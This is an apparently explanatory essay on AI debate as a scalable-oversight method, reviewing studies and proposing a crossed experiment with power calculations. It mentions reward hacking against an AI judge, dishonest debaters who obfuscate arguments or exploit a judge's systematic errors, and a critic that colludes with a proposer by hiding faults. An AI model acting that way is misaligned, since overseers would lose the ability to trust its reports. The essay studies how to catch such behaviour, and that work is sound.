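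The protocol suits arguments with plenty of overlapping evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine Alice proposing a large change to a program. Bob may be unable to find a bug, but he can estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice then has to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if some of them prove little. If she can offer only a fragile argument, the protocol rejects it, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones.

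The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three additional authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

*When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes the first complete trial of the protocol with language models. They used reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and took care to match the rewards to the theory. The players' incentives still went wrong, hence the phrase "incentive misalignment" in the paper's subtitle. Training may not find good strategies even when a proof shows that they exist.

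Ordinary debate training has had more success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also from Google DeepMind, reports training on mathematics problems with a language model as judge. When a single model trained on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Training through debate reduced this problem. The result is encouraging because rewarding models for winning might teach them to obfuscate, but the experiment measured the accuracy of answers, not whether anyone could find the flaws in long arguments.

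### Long solutions with marked errors

To measure that, researchers need long arguments with the errors already marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five such datasets. They cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and include a set of questions about surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the correct solutions and marked or described the errors in the flawed ones.

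The researchers asked models whether each solution was correct, and compared any error a model named with the one the expert named. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest were o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives the best score on each test.

| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the marked error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
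| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |

The columns use different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly. F1 here is for the "correct" label, and a model that approved every science solution would have scored 0.67. Still, the two abilities are clearly distinct. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. In a debate, a model like that could rightly object to an argument and then point the judge to the wrong step.

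Models missed some errors that could be found. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct science solution alongside the flawed one, it named the marked error 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model that saw only the flawed solution. People also found the task hard. A clinician working alone identified 34% of the marked errors in the medical solutions.

The hardest arguments were those that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of them, compared with 26% for the human experts. The experts often disagreed, so some of these cases may have had no clear answer.

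Researchers could use these datasets to check whether a debater finds the real flaw or wins with a false objection, which they can't learn by counting correct verdicts. But the datasets are a milder test than the physics debates. The surgery, law and Lojban solutions average only 10 to 13 sentences, and experts either found or planted every marked error. Recchia and colleagues also warn that a model trained to deceive might make different kinds of error. They tested models working alone, so it is unknown whether an opponent in a debate would find more of the flaws, or how quickly its ability to find them would decline as a solution grew from a dozen steps to 50.

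## Whether success with hidden facts carries over, step by step

Getting from "debate helped judges who had not read a story" to "debate will help evaluators who cannot follow the reasoning" takes three steps:

1. Debate also helps when the judge lacks real expertise, and not just a story.
2. Debate also helps when the judge has the facts but can't work out what follows from them.
3. Debate also helps when no short check settles the question and the answer rests on a long chain of reasoning.

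There is some evidence that success with hidden facts carries over to real expertise, at least where the expertise consists of facts that someone can state. Whether it carries over to limited reasoning depends on the task, and the hidden-passage experiments provide almost no support for its carrying over to long chains.

### From a story to real expertise

Stories are unusually well suited to being the hidden information in these experiments because everything relevant is in one text, both debaters have it, and software can confirm a quote. The story also determines what is true about its own events, whereas a quote from a medical article proves only that somebody wrote it. Khan and colleagues limit their results to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they note, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that supports the wrong answer, and the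 judge couldn't find out. They expect other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

Questions about a story also come with an answer key. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to pick the answer the question's writer had marked correct, so on an ambiguous question a judge could consider what the writer probably had in mind, which someone asking an AI system for medical advice can't do. The judges also had no prior opinion about what happens in an obscure science fiction story, whereas people often have opinions about medicine or technology.

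Two studies have tried debate on real claims with judges who had opinions about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judges could question it.

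Carro and colleagues ran five experiments on scientific and technological discoveries, with 507 people in total. One tested consultancy and another tested ordinary debate. In a third, people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. In the other two, participants discussed the debate afterwards with other people or with two AI models.

Judges in the COVID-19 study could use only the arguments, and Carro and colleagues told theirs not to consult the internet, chatbots or books. Both studies therefore still tested hidden information, but the hidden material was published evidence instead of a story. The COVID-19 study also made that material less trustworthy. Its researchers deliberately included misinformation in the web sources they gave the AI advisers, so a dishonest debater could cite a real page in support of a false claim.

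The table shows accuracy before and after the arguments, according to what judges believed about the subject in general.

| Claims | Judges' general belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| COVID-19 | Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Discoveries | Correct | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Discoveries | False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

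Across all COVID-19 judges, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges about equally. This is encouraging, because debate would be of little use if it worked only on people without opinions.

Debate's real advantage over consultancy is probably smaller than ten points, though. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then invited back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practiced as a group. They knew hardly more about the claims beforehand, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

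As with the stories, the lead also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. The session counts imply that judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. A consultant who was right with probability *q* would match debate when

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*) = 0.70

which gives a *q* of about 0.70. The same sum for human consultants arguing about stories gave 0.86. On these claims, an adviser who is right three times out of four would on average serve people slightly better than a debate would. But judges started out right 61% of the time in the sessions with a wrong consultant, so bad advice cost them 24 points, and debate is meant to protect against exactly that.

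The discoveries study had fewer judgments, but in its debates, judges who started out wrong switched answers more often than those who started out right. The percentages imply that 38 judges were right before the debate and 54 were wrong. Of those who were right, 4 switched to the wrong answer (11%), and of those who were wrong, 19 switched to the right one (35%). Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (*p* is about 0.01). In consultancy, 18 of the 41 judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer (44%), and 16 of the 39 who started out wrong switched to the right one (41%). We would expect such similar rates if the arguments moved people without regard to the truth. The consultancy judges' average confidence nevertheless rose from 57% to 73%.

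Two results are reasons for caution about this. People who started with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right after a debate. When people answered a different question about the same subject, their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not clearly better than guessing. Judges can learn what they need for one question from a debate without gaining the expertise to answer another.

Carro and colleagues also required each debater to stay consistent with a general position, which made the dishonest debater's job harder than it might be in practice. In the question about American policy towards supersonic airliners, the dishonest debater had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The honest debater replied by citing Concorde, which entered service in 1976. A judge who had heard of Concorde could recognise the answer without looking it up.

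Carro and colleagues suggest that most of their AI judges gained nothing from debate because they had already learned the relevant facts in training. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the subject. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers told these judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to abandon it for good reasons, so the figures may partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions.

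Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that debate can help people who lack facts about the real world. The gains are smaller than on stories, and final accuracy is much lower.

### Expertise that nobody can quote

The hidden facts in both studies could each be stated in a sentence. For example, the supercomputer Frontier was the first public machine to reach a billion billion calculations a second. Anyone with a search engine could have found most of these facts, but much of what experts know is harder to state briefly or look up.

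*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, on knowledge that people show in competent work but are "unable to describe". A dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles may know at a glance that one looks wrong. If asked why, the dermatologist will give reasons, but those reasons may not have produced the judgment. The paper also quotes a legal writer who distinguishes a judge's ruling from the judge's "rationalization" of it.

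Debaters have to put their case into words, so an honest debater who has a sound judgment but can't explain it may lose to a dishonest one with a tidy argument. Barnes ran into this problem in her physics debates, where an expert's suspicion was sometimes only a feeling. AI systems may have the same problem. Khan and colleagues point out that a stronger model may have "parametric knowledge", which it absorbed in training and can't easily cite or verify.

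The debater could show the judge examples instead of giving reasons, but the judge could learn little about the expert's method from only a few. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that learn from watching professionals, notes that many models of an expert's method fit any finite set of observations. Suppose a diagnosis depends on five signs, each present or absent. A rule must answer yes or no for each of the 32 combinations of signs, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Seeing the expert's verdicts on ten of the combinations still leaves 2²² rules, or about 4.2 million.

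A sensible judge would ignore most of those rules because they are absurd. But a dishonest debater needs only one plausible rule that fits the ten cases and gives the wrong answer for the eleventh, and the debater may get to choose some of the ten cases.

A judge could instead rely on a system's track record. If the system has assessed 500 moles and biopsies later confirmed 470 of its verdicts, the judge can check those numbers without understanding how the system decides. This works only where the correct answers eventually become known and the new case resembles the old ones. It also makes a debate about the new mole largely unnecessary.

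### From missing facts to limited reasoning

A hidden-passage debate helps mainly by showing the judge facts. A judge who already has those facts gains nothing from seeing them again, except perhaps a hint about where to look. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* draws a similar conclusion from the earlier research, noting that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

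The best reply is that a good quote and a good counterexample are both hard to find and easy to check. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, finding the decisive passage could mean reading a whole story of about 27,700 characters, while checking it meant reading at most 250. A factor of 8051 or an input that makes a program fail saves the judge work in the same way, even though the judge has the whole number or program from the start. On this view, the experiments tested a division of labour in which the debaters search and the judge checks, and that can also work when the judge is limited in reasoning rather than in access to the text.

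The gains on code and logic puzzles support this reply. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely rose.

But checking takes more skill in these cases than with a story. A judge who is told that a program fails on a certain input has to run it or trace it by hand. On the PrOntoQA logic problems, the honest debater often identified the flaw, but Kenton and colleagues' judge didn't use it. So a short check has to exist, and the judge has to be able and willing to do it.

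The hidden-passage experiments provide some evidence that better reasoning makes judges more accurate. Judges who read the same transcript of a debate about obscure fiction have the same quotes and arguments, and none has extra facts about the story. If one judge does better than another, the likely reason is better reasoning. Khan and colleagues had several models judge the same debates, and the more capable judges were more accurate. Without any new information about the story, GPT-4-Turbo also improved by about 6 points when the researchers showed it up to four finished debates with the right answers, and by 4 points when it took a majority vote over several of its own verdicts.

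A judge's reasoning ability therefore limited how much debate helped, even when the judge mainly lacked facts. A judge who reasons less well should gain less from the same transcript. This is a reason not to assume that debate will make up for whatever the judge lacks.

Another difficulty is that short checks mostly work in one direction. One failing input proves that a program is wrong, but no single input proves that it is right. When the program is right, an honest critic has nothing to show, and the judge has to draw a conclusion from the critic's silence. Suppose that 70% of programs are right and that the critic finds a failing input for 80% of the wrong ones. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the program is right is

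0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92

If the critic finds only 30% of the faults, its silence raises the figure only from 70% to 77%. A critic that is cooperating with the proposer might find every fault and report none, so its silence would not be evidence that there are no faults. To use a short check fully, the judge has to know how good the critic is at finding faults and have some reason to think it is trying to expose them.

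Success with judges who lack facts could plausibly carry over, then, to judges whose reasoning is limited, where a wrong answer usually has a short refutation that the judge can check. This is true of much of programming and mathematics and of many factual disputes, but mostly not of long-term forecasts, research strategy or questions of taste. The two studies of real claims don't help show whether success carries over, and Carro and colleagues describe their own task as "structurally simple".

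### From a short check to a long chain

In the hidden-passage experiments, judges read everything the debaters wrote. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words. In the more ambitious 2018 proposal, the judge checks only one small part of a much larger argument. Khan and colleagues point out this difference and are encouraged that judging whole transcripts is already useful. But their experiment didn't test whether a judge can decide by checking only a small part, as debate would require when an argument is too long to read.

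Obfuscated arguments were rare in debates about stories, probably because debaters could settle a dispute by quoting a particular line. The success of these debates is therefore no reason to expect success where no such line exists.

Average accuracy also becomes less reassuring when debaters can choose which small claim the judge has to rule on. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended statements fixed in advance, so the results describe average cases and not the worst ones. They cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, in which a dishonest debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of small claims. If chance decides which claim the judge sees, the judge is right 95% of the time. But if an argument contains 64 such claims and the errors are independent, the probability that the judge would be wrong about at least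 one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

A dishonest debater who knew the judge's weak points and could steer the debate would nearly always find one to exploit. This is close to the worst case, because in practice the opponent also influences where the debate goes. In a 1,000-word debate about a story, by contrast, a judge who misreads one quote can still use the others.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

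No published experiment has varied only the judge's access to the text. A better design would keep the questions and debaters the same and change three things independently.

QuALITY is too easy for judges who have read the story, so the experiment needs short texts that still require a hard inference. One option is an insurance policy of about 1,500 words and a claim that it may or may not cover. Judges who haven't read the policy can only guess, and even those who have may overlook how an exclusion in one clause interacts with a definition in another. The researchers would write new policies so that no model could have memorised them, and would run a pilot to find questions that careful readers get right only about 70% of the time.

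The three things to vary are:

- **Access to the text.** Judges either see only what the debaters quote, or read the whole policy beforehand at their own pace and keep it in front of them.
- **Thinking time.** Judges have either five minutes or as long as they like. The clock starts after they have read the policy, so the limit doesn't stop them from learning the facts.
- **Argument length.** Each debater has either 100 words, enough to point to one decisive clause, or 450 words with every step of the reasoning written out.

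This makes eight combinations. Each also needs judges who answer alone, with the same access and time. These judges read no arguments, so one group can serve for both argument lengths. In total, there are eight debate groups and four groups answering alone.

The main explanations for debate's results predict different patterns. "Gain" here means the improvement over judges answering alone.

| Explanation | Text hidden | Text read, no time limit | Effect of a five-minute limit | Effect of longer arguments |
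|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters find evidence | Large gain | Little or none | Small gain even with the text, from knowing where to look | Small |
| Debaters supply short checks | Large gain | Clear gain | Larger gain, since checking is quicker than searching | None, or a smaller gain |
| Arguments use up the judge's time | Gain | No loss | Loss, mainly with long arguments | Harmful only under the time limit |
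| Long arguments hide flaws | Gain with short arguments | Gain with short arguments only | Makes the problem worse | Harmful even without a limit |

More than one explanation may be true. At 250 words a minute, two 450-word arguments take over three and a half minutes to read, so a judge with five minutes would have less than a minute and a half left to think. Two 100-word arguments take 48 seconds. If long arguments do harm only under the time limit, the cause is probably the time they take to read. If they also do harm without a limit, they are probably confusing or misleading the judge.

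The comparison between the first two columns matters most for whether success with hidden facts carries over. Suppose debate adds 25 points when the policy is hidden but nothing when judges have read it and have unlimited time. Then the hidden-passage results would mostly reflect help with finding evidence, and would give little reason to expect debate to help judges who can't follow the reasoning. If debate still adds 10 points in the second case, some of its benefit carries over.

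It would also help to include both questions that one clause settles and questions that depend on a long chain of clauses, labeled in advance. A group that sees the debaters' quotes without their arguments would also be useful, since quotes alone did better than quotes with arguments in two earlier studies.

### How many judgments it would take

Such an experiment has to be large. Take the difference that Michael and colleagues found, 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which is called 80% power. The number of judgments needed in each group is approximately

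*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With *p*₁ = 0.84 and *p*₂ = 0.74,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01 ≈ 256

If the true difference is ten points, an experiment the size of Michael and colleagues', with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, would detect it a little less than half the time. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people across ten groups, but that calculation was for a different effect. They had 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, which gave them only about a one in four chance of detecting a ten-point difference in final accuracy. A non-significant result from a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that debate doesn't help.

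With 256 judgments in each of its 12 groups, the crossed experiment would need 3,072 judgments. That is enough to measure debate's gain within one combination, but not to compare the gains in two. Comparing gains involves four groups instead of two, which doubles the variance, so detecting a ten-point difference between gains takes about 512 judgments per group, or 6,144 in all. Khan and colleagues' annotators made a similar number, 6,476, over their whole project.

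These figures assume that the judgments are independent, which they seldom are. Michael and colleagues, for example, ran several debates about the same story. If each person makes *m* judgments and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With five judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.2, and the total rises to about 7,400. In the COVID-19 study, judges averaged 8.8 debates each. If the correlation there was 0.1, its 448 debates were about as informative as 250 independent ones.

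Using models as judges would make it easy to collect enough verdicts, but verdicts on the same question still wouldn't be independent. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models, all on the same 100 questions. To learn whether debate works on questions in general, researchers would need many more questions, not just more verdicts on each.
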